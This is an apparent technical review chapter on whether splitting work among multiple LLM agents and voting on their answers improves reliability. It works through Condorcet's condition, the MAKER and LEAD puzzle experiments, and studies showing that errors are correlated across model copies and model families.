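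Unlike the ledger results, both theorems assume that the single agent can read any amount without losing accuracy. This assumption corresponds to λ = 0 in Anchan and Sen's model. As λ approaches zero, the crossover length 2(h + λs)/(λk) grows without limit, so at λ = 0 the single agent has the lower error rate at every length. With a positive λ and a finite h, splitting lowers the error rate on any sufficiently long chain.

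*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) concludes that, for transformers (the type of neural network behind these models), several agents can finish a task in fewer sequential steps than one agent only if they communicate more. But for some tasks, dividing the input lets them process a larger context without additional overhead.

### The case for more agents

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the advantage of several agents grows with the length of a task. Suppose a task has d steps, and at each step an agent must apply w different skills, each with success probability u. A step then succeeds with probability p = uʷ, and a single agent completes the task with probability pᵈ. In the multi-agent system, N agents attempt every step independently. If at least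 one is right, an aggregator picks the right answer with probability a. The system succeeds with probability

[a × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)]ᵈ

The printed definition applies a only once, but, as Anchan and Sen point out, the propositions and proofs apply it at every step.

Tang and colleagues measure the gain as the difference between the two success rates divided by the single agent's rate. Where the multi-agent system is better, the gain increases with both the number of steps, d, and the number of skills per step, w. It approaches (aN)ᵈ − 1 as w grows, and has no upper limit as d grows. With p = 0.98, three agents and a = 0.99, the gain is 22% for 20 steps and 176% for 100. With a = 0.97, the extra agents would lower the success rate, because the aggregator would fail more often than a single agent does.

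The system can fail almost every time even when the relative gain is unlimited. For 1,000 steps with a = 0.99, the three agents succeed about 25,000 times as often as the single agent, but still only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Tang and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing one Qwen-2.5-32B agent with a debate among several. On 900 generated mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks, the benefit of debate grew with difficulty, and the number of steps mattered more than the range of skills.

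The agents in this theorem do not divide the work, although people often cite it as an argument for doing so. The single agent has the same success rate per step as every other agent, so it does not suffer from a long context, and there is no handoff loss. The whole gain comes from making N independent attempts at each step, with no limit on the compute they use. Tran and Kiela exclude that advantage by fixing the total number of reasoning tokens. The two theorems therefore differ in whether the extra attempts must fit within a fixed token total, while Tran and Kiela's theorem and the ledger results differ in how they treat long contexts.

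### An audit of multi-agent designs

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that automatically design or configure a multi-agent system. As a baseline, they asked one model the same question five times and took the most common answer. The baseline usually matched or beat the frameworks on science questions, mathematics, programming and research tasks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks did better mainly on hard mathematics with the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

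They then built a task that ought to suit delegation. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of transactions by two to six investors. The model must work out when each investor could have reached a target profit, and who could have done so first or last. The calculations for any one investor depend on each other, but different agents can handle different investors.

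On this task, GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the baseline and 96.5% with a system that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed by hand. In their system, one agent identifies the investors and the target, others extract the relevant prices, and others do the calculations using only what was extracted. An ordinary program sends out the work and makes the final comparison. The whole system cost $555 to run, compared with $478 for the baseline. The automated frameworks produced only three statistically significant gains, of 4.3 to 6.6 points, at 1.9 to 5 times the baseline's cost.

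The gain was smaller for weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6% because it kept making mistakes retrieving prices and calculating with them. A fresh context can at best bring a model's error rate back to its level on short tasks, so it does little for a model that already fails at them.

Anchan and Sen attribute GPT-5's improvement to shorter contexts, but the audit did not isolate their effect. The hand-built system also followed a procedure tailored to the task and used ordinary code for steps where a model could have erred. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They also report the problems' length inconsistently, giving an average of 4,281 tokens in one place and more than 50,000 in another. If the lower figure is right, there was much less context to remove by splitting the task.

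The automated frameworks often did not divide the work. With GPT-5, the agents in one framework, DyLAN, agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Another, AFlow, searches for good designs by trying many, and half of its 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

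## Running copies and taking a vote

Repeating a prompt, as AFlow's designs often did, doesn't divide the work, but it can still make the result more reliable. Suppose three workers look up the release year of the same book, each errs independently with probability e, and the lead accepts the year that at least two of them return. If wrong workers always return the same wrong year, the lead accepts it when exactly two workers err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

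P(majority wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

With e = 0.02 this is 0.0012, about a seventeenth of one worker's error rate. For any odd number of workers, n, the binomial formula introduced earlier gives the chance that at least (n + 1)/2 of them are right. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the error rate of the vote.

| One worker | Three workers | Five workers | Seven workers |
|---|---|---|---|
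| 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 | 0.000005 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.0027 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |

When the workers' error rate e is small, the vote's error rate is roughly proportional to e² with three workers and to e³ with five. Halving e therefore cuts the vote's error rate to about a quarter with three workers and an eighth with five. At e = 0.40, even a vote among seven workers lowers the error rate only a little.

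### Condorcet's condition

In the last row of the table, each worker errs 60% of the time and extra votes make the result worse. To find where voting stops helping, subtract the error rate of a three-way vote from that of a single worker:

e − (3e² − 2e³) = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e)

The vote helps if e is below one half, because the difference is then positive, and hurts if e is above one half, because the difference is then negative. This is Condorcet's condition. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls towards zero in the first case and rises towards one in the second. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) notes that the classical theorem also assumes equally competent voters and only two options.

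The condition has to hold for each question, not just on average. A worker that errs on 2% of books may still get a particular book wrong more often than right, perhaps because a popular website gives the wrong year. Taking a vote makes a wrong answer on that book more likely.

The margin of a vote also carries information. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right:

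P(right, given a lead of d) = 1/(1 + (e/(1 − e))ᵈ)

How strongly a vote supports the winning answer depends only on the size of the lead, so 8 to 6 is no stronger evidence than 2 to 0. If each of 14 voters is right 70% of the time, their vote is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the split is 8 to 6.

### Many possible wrong answers

If workers return many different wrong years, the lead can use plurality, accepting the most common answer even if fewer than half of the workers gave it. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that plurality picks the right answer at least as often as majority rule does, because an answer with more than half the votes also has the most. Anchan and Sen therefore call the majority formula the pessimistic case for questions with a single correct value.

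Under plurality, the right answer doesn't have to be more common than all the wrong ones together, only more common than each of them. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that with enough independent votes, the right answer almost certainly beats a less common rival and almost certainly loses to a more common one. Suppose workers find the right year 40% of the time and otherwise return one of ten wrong years, each with probability 6%. Majority rule would get worse with every pair of workers added, but plurality gets better. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent votes return the most common answer with probability at least

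1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the two most common. Here A = 11 and γ = 0.34, so 100 votes are right at least 97% of the time. If a single wrong year had a probability of 45% instead, more votes would only make that year more certain to win.

Plurality voting also needs answers that match. Matching is easy when the answers are years but hard when they are long texts, and *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) warns that votes scatter when there are many possible answers.

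An answer that no worker has given can't win. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) uses this fact and the current count to calculate the fewest further votes an answer needs to move into first place. Once every rival needs more votes than remain, the lead agent can stop asking. With three workers, the third is unnecessary if the first two agree. At e = 0.02 they agree 96% of the time, so a three-way vote takes an average of 2.04 lookups per book.

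### Voting and recognising the right answer

A selector needs only one worker to be right, whereas a vote needs right answers to be common. But the selector has to recognise the right answer, which a vote doesn't require. If it does so with probability a, like the aggregator in Tang and colleagues' theorem, it succeeds with probability a × (1 − eⁿ), so its error rate can't fall below 1 − a, however many workers there are. With three workers, e = 0.02 and a = 0.99, the selector errs 1% of the time, over eight times as often as a vote. With e = 0.60, the vote is right only 35% of the time and the selector 78%. Selection is therefore most useful on hard tasks whose answers are easy to check. On easy tasks, an imperfect selector can cause more failures than the workers' mistakes do.

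### Voting in the example system

In the example system, suppose three workers look up each book and an ordinary program counts their votes. Each year then reaches the lead with an error rate of 0.0012 instead of 0.02, and the whole table is right with probability

0.9988²⁰ × 0.99⁶ = 0.977 × 0.941 = 0.92

If the workers err independently, three votes per book raise the chance of a correct table from 0.63 to 0.92. Five votes raise it only to 0.940, just short of the limit of 0.941 set by the leads and the merge.

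Another option is to run the whole system three times and accept any table that appears at least twice. This takes the same number of lookups but succeeds only 69% of the time, because one wrong year disqualifies a table even if the other nineteen are right. Taking a majority vote on each year across the same three tables produces a combined table that is right about 97% of the time, if each mistake by a lead or the orchestrator spoils only one year. This is better than voting on the workers' answers alone, because it can also correct mistakes by the leads and the orchestrator.

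The books don't depend on each other, so the comparison can wait until the end. In a chain, an early error changes the input to every later step, so each step needs a vote before the next one begins. One worker completes a chain of 100 steps with e = 0.02 correctly 13% of the time. With three complete runs, at least two are right only 5% of the time. A three-way vote at each step uses the same number of calls and gets the whole chain right 89% of the time.

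### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used step-by-step voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In the tests that inspired their experiment, models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks. Their system, MAKER, gave each agent a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, then returned the next move and the resulting position, which was passed to the next agent.

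At each step, they collected answers until one led every other by k votes, instead of fixing the number of votes in advance. Since a vote's reliability depends on the winning answer's lead, this rule uses extra calls only on steps where the agents disagree.

The success rate of such a vote is easy to derive for two candidate answers. Let p = 1 − e be the probability that one vote is right. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so that exact sequence has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ. The wrong sequence is less likely than the right one by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, whatever w is. The same factor therefore relates the total chances of the two outcomes, and since these add up to 1,

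P(step right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For s steps that must all be right, this becomes

P(all right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

With k = 3 and 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives 0.34 at p = 0.99 and 0.99 at p = 0.998. At p = 0.99, raising k from 3 to 4 also brings the result to 0.99.

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote multiplies the number of steps the system can handle by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 at p = 0.99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, because each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average. The total number of votes is therefore proportional to s × ln s, which grows slightly faster than the length of the task.

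The cost rises much faster if each agent makes several moves before the vote, because two answers then match only if all their moves do. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, m moves per agent multiply the cost by roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000. Even these figures are optimistic for long runs, because the model assumes that the right answer competes with only one wrong answer at a time.

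The researchers used their tests of single moves to find the cheapest model that would give a 95% chance of success. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. It needed k = 3 to reach that target. They also ran it twice on the same 10,000 positions, and it got none of them wrong both times. With an error rate of 0.002, there would have been about 20 such positions if the errors always coincided. The test makes strong dependence between errors unlikely but could have missed weaker dependence.

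MAKER discarded badly formatted replies and any reply longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made errors coincide on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. There were many more such steps when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both.

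The full run made every move correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read the list backwards. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg, when the top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some then added disk 13 to the start of the list and others to the end. Each vote covered both the move and the new position, so votes for the same wrong move were split between two answers.

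A single successful run does not establish a 95% success rate. By the 3/n rule, about a million correct steps are compatible with an error rate after voting of up to 2.9 per million. At that rate, another run of the same length would succeed only one time in twenty. The formula gives a much lower rate, about 8 per billion at p = 0.998, but that figure depends on errors being independent and steps being equally difficult.

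### What made the puzzle suitable

The agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because each prompt contained a rule for determining the next move from the previous move and the current position. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step.

Meyerson and colleagues ran an initial test in which agents had to find the steps themselves, using multiplication problems much shorter than the puzzle. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to five levels deep, then solved the small problems and combined the results. As the number of votes increased, accuracy in the test rose to 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% for products of two six-digit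 numbers.

The exact list of disks also keeps the handoff loss, h, close to zero. Even if no agent ever errs, a chain of a million handoffs has at least a 90% chance of success only if h is below about one ten-millionth. Voting can't restore information that is missing from every copy's input.

Answers were also easy to compare, because each correct move led to one correct position and a program could count identical replies. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the system as an example of the paper's principle of dividing a task and cross-checking the parts, but calls the resemblance structural because the paper's theory uses deterministic checks instead of random votes.

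### A shorter puzzle where voting failed

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers must change places on a narrow board. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the prompt again supplied the strategy. Each agent made one move, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

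| Checkers of each colour | Moves | No voting | Lead by three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of a million moves but failed on a Checkers Jumping puzzle of 195 moves, because a few of the Checkers Jumping moves were much harder than the rest. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, a few steps had error rates above 50%. The usual mistake was to leave out one checker from a long row of the same colour when writing the new position.

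A few such steps are enough to make voting fail. If 60% of answers to one step are the same wrong answer and the rest are right, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved the longer one with 16 in 96% of runs, so length did not cause the failures.

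Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first collects several answers for a step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks agents to continue the game for eight moves from the current position or the one before, and takes a vote on the step. A model that gets a step wrong when it starts there may get it right when it starts from an earlier position. With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The comparison did not include MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies, but Pushkin and Abbé doubt that the rule would catch mistakes the model makes consistently.

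### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* applies voting to business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and finding clauses in contracts. A planner divides the task into small actions, and five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash perform each one. Software groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the vote is close, the system adds agents, up to 13 in all. A language model then selects the best-worded or most complete answer from the winning group.

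The paper claims that five agents, each with an error rate of 5%, have a combined error rate of 0.11%, and that expanding to 13 agents where needed lowers it to 3.4 errors per million actions, at 80% lower cost than using expensive reasoning models. The rate of 3.4 per million is the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. These claims depend on the paper's explicit assumption that errors are independent if the calls use different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices during generation. A new seed can change the wording and the path of the reasoning, but not what the model learned in training or the content of its input.

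The paper presents these error rates as experimental results, but according to its appendix, they follow directly from the binomial formula. That formula gives 0.116% for five agents. For 13 it gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4, and it applies only if all 13 vote on every action. The actual system starts with five and adds more only after a close vote. By the same formula, four or five of the first five agents would be wrong on 30 of every million actions. Those votes would not be close, so the system would accept the wrong answer without adding agents.

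About 11% of votes were close enough to trigger more agents. If each agent erred independently 5% of the time, two or more of five agents would err on only 2.3% of actions. The observed rate could be higher because some actions were harder than others, or because the software put equivalent answers in different groups.

The paper also estimates how strongly errors coincide, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. It reports 0.42 for a single model, 0.18 with varied temperature and 0.08 across different model families. Even at 0.08, its formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.5% for five agents, more than four times the rate it claims.

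## When copies of one model make the same mistakes

*The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. Suppose a popular website gives the wrong year for a certain novel, and a worker that looks up the novel returns that wrong year nine times in ten. With different seeds, one worker may be right while another is wrong, but each still has a 90% chance of error because both use the same model to search the same web. On most other novels, each has almost no chance of error. So if one worker gets a novel's year wrong, that is a sign that online information about the novel is misleading and that the other worker is probably wrong too.

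To put this in numbers, let θ be a worker's error rate on one particular book. The overall error rate, e, is the average of θ over all books. If seeds make two workers err independently on the same book, both are wrong with probability θ². Over all books, the probability that both are wrong is the average of θ², which is

e² + (variance of θ)

Independence would give only e². The variance is zero if every book is equally hard, and it can never exceed e(1 − e), the value it reaches when workers always get some books wrong and never err on the rest. The error correlation is the variance as a share of this maximum:

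ρ = (variance of θ) / (e(1 − e))

Errors can therefore be independent for any given book and still be strongly correlated across the whole list. Changing the seed gives a new draw with the same θ.

### A common cause

The simplest model of shared errors, which Anchan and Sen use as their worked example, has a single common cause. With probability ρ, all copies return the same result, which is wrong with probability e. Otherwise, each copy errs independently with probability e. Each copy still has error rate e, and the correlation between any two is exactly ρ. For a vote among three workers,

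P(majority wrong) = ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e² − 2e³)

Adding votes shrinks the second term towards zero as long as e is below one half, but it doesn't change the first term, ρe, which is the shared-failure floor.

In the example system, e = 0.02 and a lead accepts the majority answer for each of twenty books. The table shows the chance that the years for all twenty books are right after the leads have accepted answers and the merge has combined them.

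| Error correlation (ρ) | Three votes per book | Unlimited votes per book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With ρ = 0.3, three votes raise the chance of a correct table from 0.63 to 0.82. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.92. More votes, however many, add only about one percentage point in total, because 0.6% of books still get a wrong year.

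Agreement among workers also becomes much weaker evidence that they are right. With ρ = 0.3, three workers are all wrong on one book in 167, compared with one in 125,000 if their errors were independent.

A selector that recognises right answers can't get below the floor either, because when a common cause makes every copy wrong, there is no right answer to select. If it recognises a right answer 99% of the time, its error rate with unlimited copies is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.006, or about 1.6%.

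The tokens used for extra copies could instead let one worker reason for longer. Anchan and Sen show that, for a large enough budget, the copies do better if their error floor is below the lowest error rate that longer reasoning can reach. In the example, longer reasoning would have to bring a single worker's error rate below 0.6% to do better than the copies.

### The effective number of workers

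When workers return numerical estimates, the orchestrator can average them. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of workers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three workers are worth 1.9 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. Adding more workers can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3.

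This formula measures the precision of an average, and putting its result into the voting formula gives wrong answers. Three independent workers with e = 0.02 vote wrongly on 0.12% of books. By this formula, unlimited copies with the same e and ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to slightly more than three independent workers, yet under the common-cause model they vote wrongly on 0.6% of books.

### Different floors for the same correlation

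The floor ρe follows from assuming a common cause that fixes every copy's answer. In general, a large vote is wrong on books where most copies are wrong (θ above one half), and ρ alone doesn't determine how many such books there are. All three patterns below have e = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3.

| How θ varies between books | Error of three votes | Error of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.7% | 0.6% |
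| 0.31 on 6.4% of books, 0 on the rest | 1.5% | 0% |
| Just over 0.5 on 2.5% of books, 0.008 on the rest | 1.3% | 2.5% |

In the second pattern, the hard books are hard for every worker, but the right year still has the most support, so it wins if there are enough votes. In the third, the wrong year has slightly more support on 2.5% of books, and extra votes make it more likely to win. With unlimited votes, the chance of a correct table would be 0.94 in the second pattern and 0.57 in the third, below the 0.63 without voting. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) likewise states that shared causes create an error floor exactly when they can push the voters below chance.

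Anchan and Sen give an upper bound on the share of books with θ above one half. Since θ averages e and has variance ρe(1 − e), only a limited share of books can lie as far from the average as one half:

share ≤ ρe(1 − e) / (ρe(1 − e) + (½ − e)²)

With e = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3, the bound is 2.5%, and the third pattern can come arbitrarily close to it. A single worker's error rate is 2%, so if we know only e and ρ, we can't be sure that a large vote beats a single worker. With the same e, we could be sure if ρ were below 0.24. For an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, roughly what Anchan and Sen saw in their arithmetic pilot, the common-cause floor is 0.7% and the bound is 3.1%.

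Variation in difficulty helps a chain of steps, as an earlier section showed, but it hurts a vote. In that section's example, a tenth of tasks have e = 0.2 and the rest have e = 0. A vote among three workers then errs on 0.1 × (3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³) = 1.04% of tasks, compared with 0.12% if every task had the average e of 0.02. The chain's success rate and, when e is below one half, the vote's error rate are both convex functions of e, so variation in e raises both.

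### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out in 1985 that some inputs are harder than others for every team, so programs can fail together even when the teams have no contact. In their model, each input has its own probability θ that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs then both fail with probability e² plus the variance of θ, where e is the mean of θ.

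In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake in geometry.

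In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 23 language models in five agent systems to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the original 200-case entrance test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 inputs expected if programs failed independently.

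Changing the programming language or agent system did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

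Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But much of this benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote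 all the programs, the figures were only 27% and 24%.

Those single-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94 with five programs compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, probably because more of them came from accurate models. An orchestrator that replaces a good model with a worse one to add variety can therefore become less reliable overall.

### Repeated answers from one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated the two kinds of dependence. They used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, in teams of 2 to 30 copies that did not communicate. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and divided each error into the model's average error on that question and the single answer's deviation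 from that average.

The deviations were almost uncorrelated between teammates (correlations from −0.01 to 0.03), so seeds made the copies independent on any given question. But over the whole set of questions, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula for the effective number of workers, 30 copies are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

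All fifteen models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which accounts for about 17% of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the rest. An audit flagged possible mistakes in the key for 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions hardly changed the results.

Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread between the copies' answers but changed team error by about 1% at most. After two rounds of debate, in which the copies saw each other's answers, the spread had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared had not changed. An orchestrator would therefore be misled if it took agreement after a discussion as a sign of accuracy.

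These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and at least one of the prompts told them to write the answer before the reasoning. The 0.906 figure may therefore be too high for models that reason before answering.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, collecting 174,384 votes. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. Repeated judgements by one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so a vote among three copies was little better than a single judgement.

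Li and Hai's figures are latent correlations, which are not on the same scale as ρ. In their model, each voter has a hidden score made up of a part that all voters share and a part of its own, and the voter errs when the score crosses a cutoff. The latent correlation is the shared part's fraction of the variance. For voters with accuracy a and latent correlation r, the error of an unlimited majority vote is

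Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example system, where a = 0.98, a latent correlation of 0.84 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.47 and a floor of 1.3%. The value of 0.3 in the example may therefore be optimistic for copies of one model, although tasks differ too much to settle the matter.

### Committees of different models

Using different models reduces the correlation between errors, but much of it remains. Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. If each model is 98% accurate, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22, nearly three times the 0.08 that *The Six Sigma Agent* reports. The error rate of a majority vote then can't fall below about 0.4%, however many workers vote. On Fermi questions, single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59,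 which makes 30 workers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

Many models even give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmarks and 71 on another. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. When models were wrong, accurate ones agreed more often than inaccurate ones. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same one of the nine wrong options. Plurality voting relies on wrong answers being scattered, so it can fail when models share errors like these.

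Shared mistakes limit how many errors a majority vote can correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

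The models' differences in accuracy explain little of the shortfall. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and a simple vote counts the weakest model's answer equally with the best model's. But if the 15 models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would still have been about 98% accurate. The actual vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would still be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best.

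The questions that nearly every model missed suggest some of the causes. Some referred to a document that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. A committee of these models would have lacked the same information. Other questions had "none of the above" or "both" as the right answer, which the models tended to avoid.

Studies disagree on whether models from different families are less likely to fail together. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found an error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Using a different formula, Bugaud put the effective number of voters at 2.9. On Fermi questions, by contrast, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of family after allowing for differences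 in ability. In the Colombian benchmark, the models that answered most alike were those of similar strength, regardless of who made them.

It is also unclear whether better models will fail together more often. Kim and colleagues' results suggest they will, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, and that GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least. The two studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests.

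### Tasks on which repeated sampling helps

Self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common answer, improves results on many reasoning tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with small Llama and Qwen models in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Compared with a single attempt, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on school mathematics and from 61.6% to 68.3% on a test of general knowledge, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on competition mathematics.

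This pattern fits the theory. A model that can do a calculation but sometimes slips will make different mistakes in different attempts, and θ stays below one half, whereas a model that has learned something false will repeat the same mistake. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run was an extreme case of occasional slips, since the model never failed twice on the same position. In the Checkers Jumping puzzle, the model repeated its mistakes on a few moves, and voting failed on those moves.

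Averaging also helps with some estimation tasks. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a lower correlation of 0.76. Averaging 30 answers reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7%, but the median model's error fell by only 2.1%.

### Measuring the correlation

The simplest way to estimate ρ is to have two workers answer each of many questions with known answers, and count how often both are wrong. If d is the share of questions on which both err, then

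ρ = (d − e²) / (e(1 − e))

This estimate is imprecise when errors are rare. Suppose two workers each look up 1,000 books, with e = 0.02, and both are wrong on the same six. If their errors were independent, we would expect only 0.4 such books, so the errors clearly coincide more often than chance would explain, and the formula gives ρ = 0.29. But a count of six is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 13, which means ρ could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65.

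The measured correlation also depends on the questions. It comes from differences in their difficulty, so a list of famous novels and a list of obscure ones can give different values for the same model. Mistakes in the answer key inflate the correlation, because all the copies that give the true answer are marked wrong on the same question.

Nogueira and colleagues compare the failures of each pair of programs on a common set of tests. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on F₁F₂/T tests on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share an average of 1.2 failures. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, 72% did. This calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess reflects hard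 tests. That part of the excess still matters to someone who plans to take a vote, because hard tests make the vote fail.

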